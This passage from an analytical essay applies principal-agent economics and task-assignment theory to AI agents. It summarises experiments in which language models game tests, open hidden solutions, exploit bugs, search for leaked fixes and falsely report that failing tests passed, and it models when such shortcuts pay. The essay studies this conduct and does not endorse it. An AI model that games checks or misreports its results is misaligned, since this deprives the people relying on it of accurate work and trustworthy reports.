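The experiment varies the prompt but not the training, so it does not show how models respond to the rewards that shaped them in training. Another of Malenfant's tests comes closer, using GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With Muse, GEPA raised team success from 22% to 100% while queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. All three sets of rewritten instructions used this pattern and directed Muse to the option with the next-highest value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

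Rewriting instructions differs from training a model's parameters, but both keep whatever raises the score. Here the score rewarded the outcome, and the optimisation found a way to get it without the effort. A second method, CREDIT, compared games that looked identical to the agents but had different unsafe options, and gave credit for a query only if the query improved the result. Muse then queried every time and succeeded in all three versions. As in Baker's analysis of performance measures, the result depended on whether the score rose with the work the principal wanted.

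### Doubts about treating AI systems as economic agents

Some researchers doubt that principal-agent economics has much to offer on AI, even for AI models whose behavior tracks their payoffs well. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees, arguing that economists have studied agency failures in many settings, so those who think AI is radically different bear the burden of argument. Much of this dispute concerns agency rents, the gains an agent can keep because the principal cannot fully observe it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence over society, and Hanson took this to imply enormous rents. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough, since the worst harm would come later, from what the systems did with the influence they had built up. Standard principal-agent models cover only losses on the delegated task, not what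 the agent does afterwards.

The theory's predictions also depend heavily on details. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the building contractor, the best bonus for punctuality is zero when attention to one task is a perfect substitute for attention to the other. The existing literature therefore doesn't show how much a principal will lose by delegating to AI. Complex tasks and poor monitoring would tend to raise the loss. Competition would tend to lower it, and operators can copy an AI agent far more cheaply than an employer can train another worker.

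A more serious doubt is that economists' models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas many worries about advanced AI are about actions that nobody foresaw. Economists have also seldom modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent. They can model a principal who overlooks some of the agent's actions, but the result then follows almost directly from the assumption. If the agent would gain from a harmful action that the principal has overlooked, it takes that action.

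Hanson answers that the conclusions of supply and demand also follow directly from its assumptions, and people still find it useful. He adds that human principals overlook things too. Both points are fair, but the difficulty remains, because a principal cannot use a model to discover an action that the model leaves out. Even a software firm dividing up its backlog may reward an agent for passing tests without realising that the agent can read the answers on the same disk.

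Critics also point out that AI systems sign no enforceable contracts and earn no wages. The lack of wages matters little, since computing time could replace them. One reply about contracts is that a developer shapes a model's aims directly, so there is nothing for a court to enforce. This holds only if training instils the aims the developer intended. Another reply is that people would stop using agents they could not hold to an agreement, which assumes they would notice the problem in time and be able to stop.

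### When a shortcut pays

Reward hacking depends on a shortcut to a passing score. Let p be the probability that honest work passes, and q the probability that a shortcut passes without anybody noticing. A pass is worth V to the agent, and getting caught costs it L. If honest work and the shortcut take equal effort, honest work is worth pV on average and the shortcut qV − (1 − q)L. The shortcut therefore pays when

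p < q − (1 − q)L/V.

Greater difficulty lowers p but often leaves q unchanged, because a stored answer to a hard problem is as easy to copy as a stored answer to an easy one. In the running example, suppose that a shortcut passes unnoticed 70% of the time and carries no penalty when caught. Honest work is then the better choice only if its chance of passing is above a cutoff of 70%. On hard tasks, agent A's chance is 80% and B's is 50%, so the shortcut is better for B but not for A. On routine tasks, it is better for neither. A penalty for caught shortcuts equal to the value of a pass lowers the cutoff to 40%, which makes honest work the better choice for B too. If the shortcut also saves effort, the cutoff rises. Hard tasks usually need more honest effort, so difficulty can make a shortcut more attractive both by lowering p and by increasing the effort saved.

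This pattern can appear even if the model never makes this calculation. Honest attempts at hard tasks rarely earn a reward during training, so if a shortcut is available, it will account for a larger share of the rewarded attempts than on easier tasks. Training then makes the model more likely to take shortcuts on similar hard tasks.

### Experiments that vary difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat. In the difficulty experiment, these were a hidden file containing the solution and a bug in the game's rules. A program recorded whenever a model used either one, so no one had to judge from a transcript whether it had cheated.

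One experiment made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. Five models played each game at five difficulty levels, with 10 runs per combination, for a total of 750 runs. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose with each increase in difficulty.

With only ten runs per combination, five hacks are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 24% to 76%, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step in it. Harder versions of Tower of Hanoi and the tile puzzle also take more moves, which gives a model more chances to look through the files or break a rule by accident. Wordle doesn't have this problem because its harder versions allow fewer guesses. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger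 the bug by accident. They argue that many hacks are deliberate, citing reasoning in which models recalled the rules before breaking them.

In related experiments on the same three games, the models hacked less when the prompt forbade it, but none stopped entirely. Raising the stated stakes had little effect, though two of the five models hacked less when the prompt threatened to replace them if they lost. In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. If an agent hacks early in a long assignment, the principal therefore has reason to expect more hacking later in it.

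A model's use of one kind of shortcut was a poor predictor of its use of another. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on sequences of three games. On average, the models exploited planted bugs in 35% of sequences but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4% when given the chance. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of sequences. Grok 4.1 Fast opened hidden solutions in 56%.

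Similar behaviour appears in realistic programming work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding agents 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Each agent tried each task three times in a sandbox. Gui had removed the later versions of the code, which contained the fixes, but nearly every model still searched for the answer. Agents usually began with an honest attempt and searched the project's history when they got stuck. Some then searched the rest of the machine. Gui reports that such searches were rare on easy problems and that more models searched on harder ones.

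The evidence on difficulty is weaker than the evidence that the searches happen. Gui selected all 20 tasks for being challenging, which leaves a narrow range of difficulty to compare. The selection also relied on how much an agent's results varied between attempts, which excludes tasks that agents always fail. Some behaviour that Gui counts as cheating, such as listing installed packages, can be ordinary debugging. The paper lists nine models but reports results for eight.

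Gui thinks the searches are a habit learned in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. Searches in the sandbox fit this explanation, since none could succeed. But an agent could still have calculated that searching was worthwhile, because it cannot know that a search will fail until it has tried.

### Tasks with no honest solution

ImpossibleBench alters coding tasks so that their tests contradict the specification or each other, which means no honest solution can pass. Any pass is therefore a cheat, and the right response is to report the contradiction. The benchmark shows what agents do when p is zero, but by itself it cannot show how cheating changes as p falls.

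Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used it in *Breaking Bad* to study what happens inside a model before it cheats. They had three open-weight models write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks that were going well or badly. Their measure of "task badness" was the average difference between the two sets of stories in the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The measure rose when they told a model that its fix had failed more times, and levelled off at about ten failures.

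In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness, measured in the model's activations, rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of their overall size over the ten turns before a cheat, but barely changed in runs without cheating. A randomly chosen cheating run showed a larger rise than a randomly chosen honest one 77% of the time. However, no particular level predicted a cheat: 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which others cheated.

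The researchers also changed the activations directly. On a task where Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39%. On another task, adding it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. After the moderate subtraction, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible but spent longer trying honest fixes. A larger subtraction ended the cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs Qwen then repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A principal who relied on this method could get false reports of success instead of cheating.

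These interventions are the best evidence that something like accumulated failure causes cheating, though they cover only two tasks and one model. The pattern was weaker in Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so it would be a poor way to detect cheating in that model. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on impossible coding tasks. Sonnet cheated on 21.7%, Opus on 2.8% and Haiku on 1.7%. An analysis planned after the experiment found that a run of failures did not distinguish cheating attempts from other attempts. The two results are compatible if a low chance of honest success leads agents to cheat. An agent can learn that its chance is low by failing repeatedly, or by reading a contradictory test at the start.

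### The kind of shortcut matters too

Difficulty alone does not explain the results of Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven AI agents to build statistical models from invented data and to raise the score on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that worked on the public data but not on a hidden set. Every agent faced 180 tasks, and two language models judged whether its final solution was a reward hack. They judged 57% of runs to be hacks, but the rate varied greatly with the shortcut:

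| Shortcut on offer | Runs judged to be hacks |
|---|---|
| The same people or devices appear in the training and test data | 82.5% |
| Test records have near-copies in the training data | 72.5% |
| The data contain no pattern, so only fitting the test labels can help | 16.3% |

The task with no pattern did not draw the most recorded cheating, even though honest success was least likely there. Its labels were coin flips, so no honest method could reliably beat 50%. The scoring partly explains this result. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models, although their instructions forbade it. Prasad and colleagues told the judges not to count this as a hack if the final solution did not incorporate the leaked labels and did no better than chance on the hidden data. The 16.3% rate therefore describes what agents submitted and understates how often they broke the rules. The two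 judges also disagreed most on this task, with rates of 11.7% and 21.0%.

The shortcuts also differ in how much they look like normal work. Predicting a device's next reading from its earlier ones is a sensible method in many real projects, so an agent told only to raise the public score might use it without intending to cheat. In half the runs, Prasad and colleagues added an explicit warning against such leaks, and the average rate fell only from 60% to 54%. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain most of the hacks, but an agent may still use a shortcut that resembles good practice more readily than one that amounts to copying the answers.

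The study also provides some evidence that agents hack more often when a task is harder. Across all three tasks, the rate of hacks fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 53% with 10,000 and 48% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data make the honest pattern easier to learn. With 100 rows, an agent has only 80 training rows to work out the influence of 50 variables. But the rate did not fall this way when the same people or devices appeared in both sets, where the shortcut remained the easiest route to a high score. More data may also make the shortcut harder, since finding near-copies among 100,000 rows takes more computation than among 100.

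### What difficulty does to a success rate

Together, the experiments suggest that agents take shortcuts more often as honest success becomes less likely, if a usable shortcut exists. Models differ widely in how often they do so. A hard task therefore changes how an agent fails as well as how often, and some failures that would have been visible on a routine task look like successes.

Suppose that an agent always tries honest work first, as Gui's agents usually did. If the attempt fails, it uses a shortcut with probability g, and the shortcut passes unnoticed with probability q. The principal then sees a pass rate of

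p + (1 − p)gq,

while the agent's true reliability is still p. Take g = 0.4 and q = 0.7, both invented. On tasks where honest work succeeds 98% of the time, false passes make up about 0.6% of all attempts. Where it succeeds half the time, they make up 14%, and the observed pass rate is 64%. The error grows with difficulty even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat after each failure. If the inclination also rises, the error grows faster. An agent that goes straight to the shortcut without trying honest work loses its genuine successes as well.

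If two agents have the same g and q, these false passes make the weaker agent look closer to the stronger than it is, because it has more failures to disguise. If they differ in g, an agent that reports its failures can have a lower pass rate than one that completes fewer tasks but hides its failures.

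## Matching hard tasks to the agents most likely to succeed

To see who should get the hard tasks, it helps to set shortcuts aside and hold effort fixed. The agents in the running example then succeed at their stated rates: 98% on routine tasks and 80% on hard ones for A, and 95% and 50% for B. If A takes h of the ten hard tasks, the expected number of successes is

0.80h + 0.98(10 − h) + 0.50(10 − h) + 0.95h = 14.8 + 0.27h.

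The best choice is h = 10, with A on all the hard tasks and B on all the routine ones, which yields 17.5 successes. An even split yields 16.15, and giving A the routine tasks yields 14.8.

The gain of 0.27 successes comes from swapping two tasks. Moving a hard task from B to A adds 0.30 successes, and moving a routine task from A to B to make room loses 0.03. A is better at both kinds of task, so the best allocation depends on where its lead is larger. Economists call this comparative advantage. B has it in routine work, despite being worse at it than A, because B trails A by less there than on hard tasks.

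The same rule can keep the better agent off the hard tasks. Suppose agent C succeeds at 95% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones, while agent D succeeds at 60% and 50%. C leads by only 10 percentage points on hard tasks but by 35 on routine ones. If there are ten tasks of each kind and each agent can take ten, C should do the routine tasks and D the hard ones. This yields an expected 14.5 successes, compared with 12 if they swap.

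### The general problem

With more agents and more kinds of task, the principal needs a systematic method. Let agent i succeed at a task of type k with probability pᵢₖ, and let each success be worth vₖ. There are nₖ tasks of type k, and agent i has room for cᵢ tasks. The principal chooses xᵢₖ, the number of type-k tasks that go to agent i, to maximise

Σᵢ Σₖ vₖ pᵢₖ xᵢₖ

subject to three conditions:

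- Σₖ xᵢₖ ≤ cᵢ, so no agent gets more than it has room for
- Σᵢ xᵢₖ ≤ nₖ, so nobody does a task twice
- xᵢₖ ≥ 0

This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly even for thousands of tasks. The solution also gives the value λᵢ of one more slot with each agent. The best assignment gives every task to the agent with the highest vₖpᵢₖ − λᵢ. In the running example, any values work if a slot with A is worth between 0.03 and 0.30 more than a slot with B. A difference in that range sends hard tasks to A and routine ones to B.

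For AI agents, this price is often an actual monetary cost, because an operator can usually run more copies of a model by paying for them. If A costs no more than B and has no capacity limit, it should do all 20 tasks, for 17.8 expected successes. If A costs more per task than B, the principal should use A for everything when the difference is below 3% of a task's value and B for everything when it is above 30%. Between those thresholds, the best assignment is again A on the hard tasks and B on the routine ones.

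A task's value matters as much as the agents' success rates. A routine task worth more than ten times as much as a hard one should go to A first, because 3% of the larger value exceeds 30% of the smaller. In practice, the principal also has to estimate the success rates. It can often pass a task to a stronger agent after a weaker one has failed.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Adding up successes makes sense only if each success is useful by itself, but many projects fail if any step fails. The economist Michael Kremer modelled such projects in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory's simplest form, the chance that a project succeeds is the product of the chances that its steps succeed, so small differences compound. A completes a chain of ten routine steps 82% of the time and B 60%, although their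 success rates on each step differ by only three percentage points.

Suppose two projects have two hard steps each, and agents A and B can each do two steps. A succeeds at a step with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. If each agent does both steps of one project, the expected number of finished projects is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. If they split each project, the expected number is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80. The expected number of successful steps is the same either way, but giving each project to one agent puts more of them in the same project. The gain is the square of the difference between the agents' success rates, so it disappears when they are equally good.

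The result reverses when two agents attempt the same hard task, only one needs to succeed, and the principal can recognise a correct answer.

| What the principal needs | A with A, B with B | A with B, twice |
|---|---|---|
| Each success counts separately | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Both must succeed | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Either may succeed | 1.71 | 1.80 |

*Expected successes, or expected completed units, from two attempts by A and two by B*

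These figures assume that failures are independent. Two attempts by the same model may well contain the same mistake, which makes the second less useful as a backup and strengthens the case for mixing in the bottom row.

Grouping strong agents also doesn't mean that one agent should do whole projects. Suppose the running example's 20 tasks form ten projects, each with one hard step and one routine step. About 6.3 projects succeed if each agent takes five whole projects, compared with 7.6 if A does every hard step and B does every routine step.

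Even when a project succeeds only if every step does, a principal may want to pair its best agent with its weakest, because one very poor result can outweigh several good ones. Suppose two clients each order 100 projects with two hard steps. Grouping delivers an average of 64 projects to one client and 25 to the other, while mixing delivers an average of 40 to each. Now suppose a client who receives fewer than 30 projects leaves, and that this loss is equivalent to losing 20 finished projects. Under grouping, the client served by B leaves about 85% of the time, which reduces the expected total from 89 to about 72. Under mixing, each client leaves less than 2% of the time, and the expected total stays above 79. Grouping is better only if losing a client is equivalent to losing fewer than about 11 projects.

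### Where chance assigned the work

Which of these cases applies to a given kind of work is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from a 2018 tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. To prevent collusion, the provincial government randomly paired 34 property tax collectors each month and sent the pairs to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. In *Optimal Assignment of Bureaucrats*, Bergeron, Bessone and colleagues (2022) used the results from 102 neighbourhoods to divide the collectors into a stronger and a weaker half. They then compared the pairs in another 78 neighbourhoods, where local chiefs had judged beforehand which households could afford the tax.

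Among households that the chiefs thought could pay, compliance was 1.5 percentage points higher with one strong and one weak collector than with two weak ones, and 9.5 points higher with two strong collectors than with two weak ones. The second strong collector added far more than the first, as in the O-ring model. Collectors were paired at random, so the comparison is causal, but the evidence that the two collectors reinforce each other is not overwhelming. The p-value is 0.037 by the main method but 0.109 once Bergeron and colleagues allow for errors in rating the collectors.

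They attribute the pattern mostly to effort. Strong pairs worked on more days and for longer hours, and collectors strongly preferred not to work alone, so an unreliable partner could keep even a strong collector from going out. This mechanism may not apply to AI agents, which don't skip work because a partner is unreliable. But for both collectors and AI agents, when every step of a task must succeed, an unreliable partner at one step lowers the chance of completing the whole task.

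According to the estimates, the best pairs should visit the households most likely to pay. This follows from the same rule as the running example, even though there the best agent gets the hard tasks. Strong pairs got 13.5 points more compliance from households that could pay than from those that could not, and weak pairs got 3.5 points more. Together with the 9.5-point gap, these figures imply that strong pairs had practically no advantage over weak ones with poor households. A better collector cannot help if a household has no money. Likewise, a principal should not use its best agent on tasks that every agent nearly always fails.

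Bergeron and colleagues estimate that the best assignment would raise compliance by 2.94 percentage points from an average of 8%, and revenue by 26%. To get the same compliance through higher piece rates, the government would have to pay collectors 69% more, and revenue after wages would fall by 6%. But the government never carried out the reassignment, so these gains are simulated, and such predictions can be badly wrong. Scott Carrell and colleagues predicted from earlier data that grouping strong students with weak ones would raise test scores, but scores fell when they tried it because the students formed separate subgroups within the mixed groups. This problem is less likely in the tax study, because its teams have only two members and the experiment included every type of pair that the new assignment would use.

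*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to the running example, with individual agents and two types of task. In Michigan, child protection investigators receive cases in rotation and recommend whether a child should go into foster care. A wrong decision either removes a child who would have been safe at home or leaves at home a child who is later maltreated. Baron and colleagues divide the cases into high-risk and low-risk and assign them to minimise the total harm from these errors. This is the same problem as before, with harm in place of successes.

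Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed, so an investigator's true error rate can't be known. But cases are assigned by a nearly random rotation, which is enough to identify the difference between two investigators' error rates on each type of case. If every case has to go to someone, the principal needs only those differences. Likewise, in the running example, the gaps of 0.30 and 0.03 are enough to decide the assignment without knowing the four success rates.

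Simulations with records from 2008 to 2016 suggest that reassignment would reduce unnecessary foster placements by up to 14% and also reduce the number of children left in danger. The 14% figure comes from a version that leaves no investigator worse off than under the rotation. A simpler version, which fixes only the number of cases per investigator, prevents more errors but leaves 27% of investigators at least 10% worse off. High-risk cases tend to take more work and be more distressing, so assigning more of them to the best investigators could drive those investigators away from an agency already short of staff. An AI agent's operator may likewise object to receiving only the jobs that use the most computation if every job pays the same.

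### What organisations choose to do

Some organisations deliberately send their best people to their weakest units. Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023), in *No Line Left Behind*, followed 23,608 workers on 120 production lines in six Indian garment factories for more than three years. They used daily output and workers' frequent moves between lines to estimate the productivity of each worker and each line manager. The correlation between worker and manager productivity was −0.16, so better workers tended to work under worse managers. Workers in the top quarter moved to managers in the bottom quarter about five times as often as to managers in the top quarter.

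Production managers explained why in a survey. Half said that missing a single deadline could cause significant losses, and a third said it could end the relationship with the buyer. Over 90% would move workers to help a slow line catch up. The negative correlation was also stronger when more was at stake. It was −0.173 on orders from large buyers and −0.117 on others, and it became more negative after an order arrived from the largest buyer. These results fit the example of the two clients, where the firm gives up some output to avoid one disastrous result. The timing of the change after the largest buyer's order makes the explanation more credible, but managers chose the moves, and the study did not measure whether the moves raised profit.

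Adhvaryu and colleagues also simulated the opposite policy, with the best workers under the best managers, and found that output would rise by 1% to 4%. The direction of this result is largely due to the model, which adds a worker's effect and a manager's effect on the logarithm of output. The two effects therefore multiply in output itself, so pairing high with high must raise the total. Their tests support the model, since allowing a separate effect for every combination of worker and manager improved the fit only slightly. The size of the gain is more informative than its direction, and suggests that guarding against late orders reduces these factories' output by a few per cent at most.

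The World Bank shows a similar pattern. Limodio (2020), in *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector*, linked 3,385 projects in 127 countries to 715 managers and used the Bank's ratings of project success to estimate how much each manager and each country contributed. Better managers tended to work in countries where projects did worse, and even more so after natural disasters. The study is observational, and Limodio leaves open whether the pattern reflects the Bank's preferences, the nature of its projects or its internal job market. The pattern may also be partly a statistical artifact. When a manager has few projects, an overestimate of the manager's contribution goes with an underestimate of the country's, which creates a negative correlation between the estimates even if the true contributions are uncorrelated. Managers in this study averaged fewer than five projects each, whereas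 the garment study has daily output for each worker.

An organization can sensibly send good staff to its most important posts as well as to those with poor results. *Individuals in Institutions* (Clark, Dolan and Hanson, 2025) models the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as assigning their best staff to the most important member states, to secure those countries' cooperation. In the general formula, a country's importance is part of vₖ, while its difficulty affects the success rates pᵢₖ. A country can be important without being difficult, so neither importance nor difficulty alone determines where the best manager should go.

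The people doing the work might also prefer a different allocation. *Stable Matching on the Job*, by Cowgill, Davis and colleagues, compared ways of filling positions in a large organisation's internal job market. By the firm's own measure of quality, its preferred matches were worth 33% more than random ones, while those based on workers' and managers' preferences were worth only 5% more. The workforce ranked the preference-based matches much higher, and those matches also helped workers learn new skills, while the firm's preferred matches used skills they already had. Similarly, a principal that always gives each task to the agent with the best record may never find out what the other agents can do.

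### When competence makes reliability costly

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent's success rate is fixed. *Relational Contracts When the Agent's Productivity Inside the Relationship Is Correlated with Outside Opportunities* (Wagner, 2011) instead treats reliability as something the agent chooses. A manager decides how competent a worker to hire. In each period, the worker can pursue a side opportunity worth b, such as private consulting, or give it up to do something worth v to the manager, which Wagner calls acting reliably. More competent workers have better side opportunities, so they give up more by acting reliably.

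The two cannot write an enforceable contract about this. If they meet only once, the manager has no reason to pay a reward after the fact, and the worker takes the side opportunity. If they expect to keep working together, the manager can promise a reward and have a reason to pay it. In a simplified version, suppose cooperation ends for good after a broken promise, and let δ be the weight the manager gives to the next period relative to the present one. The reward must be at least b. By breaking the promise, the manager saves b once but loses v − b in every later period, which is worth δ(v − b)/(1 − δ) today. The worker can therefore trust the promise only if

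b ≤ δv.

Now let competence c range from 0 to 1, and suppose that the side opportunity is worth c and that competence adds another c to the manager's ordinary profit. If the worker is free to pursue side opportunities, the manager can pay a correspondingly lower wage and gains 2c in total, so the best choice is the most competent worker. If the worker acts reliably, the manager gains v + c but cannot hire anyone with c above δv. With δ = 0.8, the best choice depends on v as follows:

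| Value of reliability v | Best competence c | Worker's behaviour | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Takes side opportunities | 2.00 |
| 1.15 | 0.92 | Reliable | 2.07 |
| 1.30 | 1.00 | Reliable | 2.30 |

Wagner shows that as reliability becomes more important, the competence of the worker a manager should hire can first fall and then rise. When reliability matters little, the manager hires the most competent worker and accepts the side work. When it matters more, the manager does better with a less competent worker who will be reliable. When it matters more still, the manager can credibly promise a larger reward, and hiring a competent worker makes sense again. This result holds when competence raises the value of side opportunities but does little for the value of reliability. If reliability is worth much more to the manager when the worker is competent, the trade-off disappears.

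Wagner's model fits operators better than the AI models they run. A vendor whose agent is in demand has more profitable uses for its computation than checking one customer's patch. But Wagner assumes that everybody can observe whether the worker was reliable, so the arrangement is harder to sustain when work is hard to measure. Ghosh found that the small Haiku cheated far less often than the larger Sonnet, which suggests that capability and good conduct are separate in the AI models themselves.

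A principal should therefore estimate an agent's reliability under the conditions in which it will work, including what its operator earns from the job. The same assignment can remain the best one even if the operator neglects the work considerably. In the running example, A should keep the hard tasks as long as its lead over B on them exceeds its lead of 3 percentage points on routine work. If A's operator economised only on the hard tasks, A's success rate on them would have to fall from 80% to below 53% before the principal would do better by swapping the two agents' work.

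## Trying a cheaper agent first and escalating

In the running example, the best assignment puts A on the hard tasks and B on the routine ones, so the principal must be able to tell which tasks are hard. A bug report often doesn't show whether the repair will take one line or a redesign. A principal who cannot tell beforehand can let a cheap agent try first and pass the task to a stronger one if the attempt fails.

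### Hierarchies that save experts' time

Garicano (2000) showed in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement for organisations in which matching problems with the people who can solve them is costly. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the rest.

In a simplified version, the cut-off depends on how the cost of training a worker compares with the cost of interrupting an expert. Suppose each question takes half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and training a worker to solve one more kind of problem costs $500 a year. The training pays for itself if the worker meets that kind of problem more than ten times a year. If better communication cuts each question to 15 minutes, the cut-off rises to 20 times a year, so workers learn less and ask more. Cheaper training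 has the opposite effect.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a hierarchy of this kind. A worker solves a share z of problems alone, and each question about the others takes up a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can then support n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

With h = 0.5, an expert can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who each solve 80%. More reliable workers therefore add value beyond the extra problems they solve, because each expert can support more of them.

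An AI system can take either position in this model, or work alone. If it knows about as much as the former routine workers, it takes over routine work, the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve, and some former workers become experts. If it knows as much as the former experts, it answers questions from the least knowledgeable people, and some former experts return to routine work. Ide and Talamàs also find that output is lower if AI is only allowed to give advice.

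In their model, a firm never puts the same AI in both positions, because the second copy can solve only what the first already could. A firm uses a weaker AI system alongside a better one only if the weaker one needs much less computation.

A strong agent's success rate on tasks that a cheaper agent has failed can differ from its usual rate. In the running example, B succeeds on 50% of hard tasks and A on 80%. If A can do every hard task that B can, then out of 100 hard tasks, B fails 50 and A can do 30 of those, or 60%. If their abilities differ more, A may do better on B's failures than on hard tasks in general.

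*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) analyses both cases. It assumes that an attempt takes the same time whichever agent makes it, so a hierarchy cannot gain from quick referrals. It can still gain if the first agent removes many problems that the second could not have solved. Suppose B improves by ten percentage points on hard tasks, starting from the case where A can do everything B can. If the new successes are all tasks that A could do, A's success rate on B's failures falls from 60% to 50%. If they are all tasks that A could not do, it rises to 75%, so the same improvement in B can make A's time either less or more valuable.

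In these models, an agent knows when it has failed. A person stuck on a problem usually knows it too, but an AI agent may confidently return a wrong answer. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when wrong, and that an agent may be reluctant to reject a request because its training favours agreeing and following instructions. The principal therefore needs another way to find failures.

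### Routing and escalation as algorithms

A router chooses an agent before any attempt. Its inputs are the text of the task, the price of each agent, and a record of which agents succeeded on earlier tasks. From that record it learns an estimate p̂ᵢ(x) of the chance that agent i will succeed on task x. If cᵢ is the agent's price, the router sends the task to the agent with the highest

p̂ᵢ(x) − λcᵢ.

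The weight λ expresses how much the principal cares about money, and with λ = 0 the router considers only accuracy. (A principal could also ask agents to bid for tasks, which raises separate problems of honesty.)

Escalation, which engineers call a cascade, uses the first attempt as additional information:

1. The cheap agent attempts the task.
2. A check, such as a test suite or a second model, gives the result a score.
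3. If the score reaches a threshold, the principal accepts the result. Otherwise, the strong agent does the task.

Let p be the cheap agent's reliability, d the share of its failures that the check detects, and f the share of its successes that the check wrongly rejects. The strong agent succeeds with probability s on the detected failures and s′ on the wrongly rejected successes. The principal then gets a success with probability

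p(1 − f) + pfs′ + (1 − p)ds.

The expected cost per task is the price of the cheap attempt and the check, plus the price of the strong agent multiplied by the share of tasks it receives. That share is pf + (1 − p)d, where p is the probability that the cheap attempt is correct, f is the probability that the check rejects correct work, and d is the probability that it catches a failure. A higher threshold for accepting work catches more failures but also rejects more good work.

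Early systems such as FrugalGPT, RouteLLM and AutoMix chose or combined models in these ways, mainly to save money. *LLMRank* (2025), using models that are now old, came within 1.8% of GPT-4-1106's quality at about a twelfth of its cost.

Another design starts with the strong agent. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, model a chain of three agents in which A can do a task or hand it to B, and B can do it or hand it to C. The agents are trained to maximise the reward from the task minus the costs of doing and delegating it. But Lu and colleagues assume that every agent can identify the task and knows the others' abilities and costs. Under that assumption, the strong agent acts as a router and has to read every task, whereas in a cascade it reads only those that the check escalates.

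### What current routers and cascades gain

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a router can get more correct answers than the best single model. On a mixture of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 92.3% correctly. An ideal router, which always chose a model that answered correctly whenever there was one, would have reached 96.7%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the potential gain was 12 points.

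Real routers captured almost none of it. On questions kept out of training, a simple learned router scored 90.6%, against 90.1% for the best single model, a difference well within the margin of error. Two routers with more elaborate designs did worse than that model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini each question with a summary of every model's strengths and asked it to pick the best model. It always picked the one with the best overall score.

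Chen concludes that a question's text contains little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. But the experiment had only 480 questions, which gave the routers little data to learn from. The ideal router, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, is also an unrealistically high standard. If 15 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, but no real router could predict which.

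A shortage of data probably isn't the whole explanation. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, one with 23,027 training questions, and reports a plateau in accuracy across routers and benchmarks. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers on accuracy and cost and found none that was best on both. Commercial routers tended to be more accurate but much more expensive, and routers in general failed to use cheaper models when those would have been good enough. Saving money on easy tasks therefore looks like a more realistic aim for a router than beating the best model.

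A cascade has more information to base its decision on, because the cheaper agent has already attempted the task. Chen paired GPT-5-nano, which answered 74.8% of questions correctly, with Opus 4.8. The cascade ran GPT-5-nano five times on each question and escalated to Opus when the answers disagreed too much. This check scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 90% of the time. On questions not used to set the escalation threshold, the cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than sending questions to Opus at random for the same total cost.

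When Chen added noise to the check until it was hardly better than a coin toss, the advantage fell to about one point. The cascade was also better than using Opus for everything only if the buyer wanted an accuracy between nano's and Opus's. For the lowest cost per correct answer, nano alone did just as well.

### How good the check must be

In the running example, suppose B tries a hard task first, and A gets every failure that the check detects. Assume for now that the check never rejects good work and that A is as likely to succeed on B's failures as on any other hard task. The chance of success is then

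0.5 + 0.5 × d × 0.8 = 0.5 + 0.4d.

Sending the task straight to A succeeds 80% of the time. Escalation is more accurate only if the check catches more than three quarters of B's failures (d > 0.75). If it catches 60%, escalation succeeds 74% of the time. False alarms raise the required d slightly, to 0.75 + 0.25f, because A sometimes fails on a task that B had done correctly.

For the first attempt, an agent that admits failure can be better than one that succeeds slightly more often but disguises some of its failures. Suppose, as before, that B tries a shortcut after 40% of its honest failures and that 70% of those shortcuts pass unnoticed. If every other failure is visible, the check detects 72% of failures, and escalation succeeds 78.8% of the time. If B always reported its failures, escalation would succeed 90% of the time.

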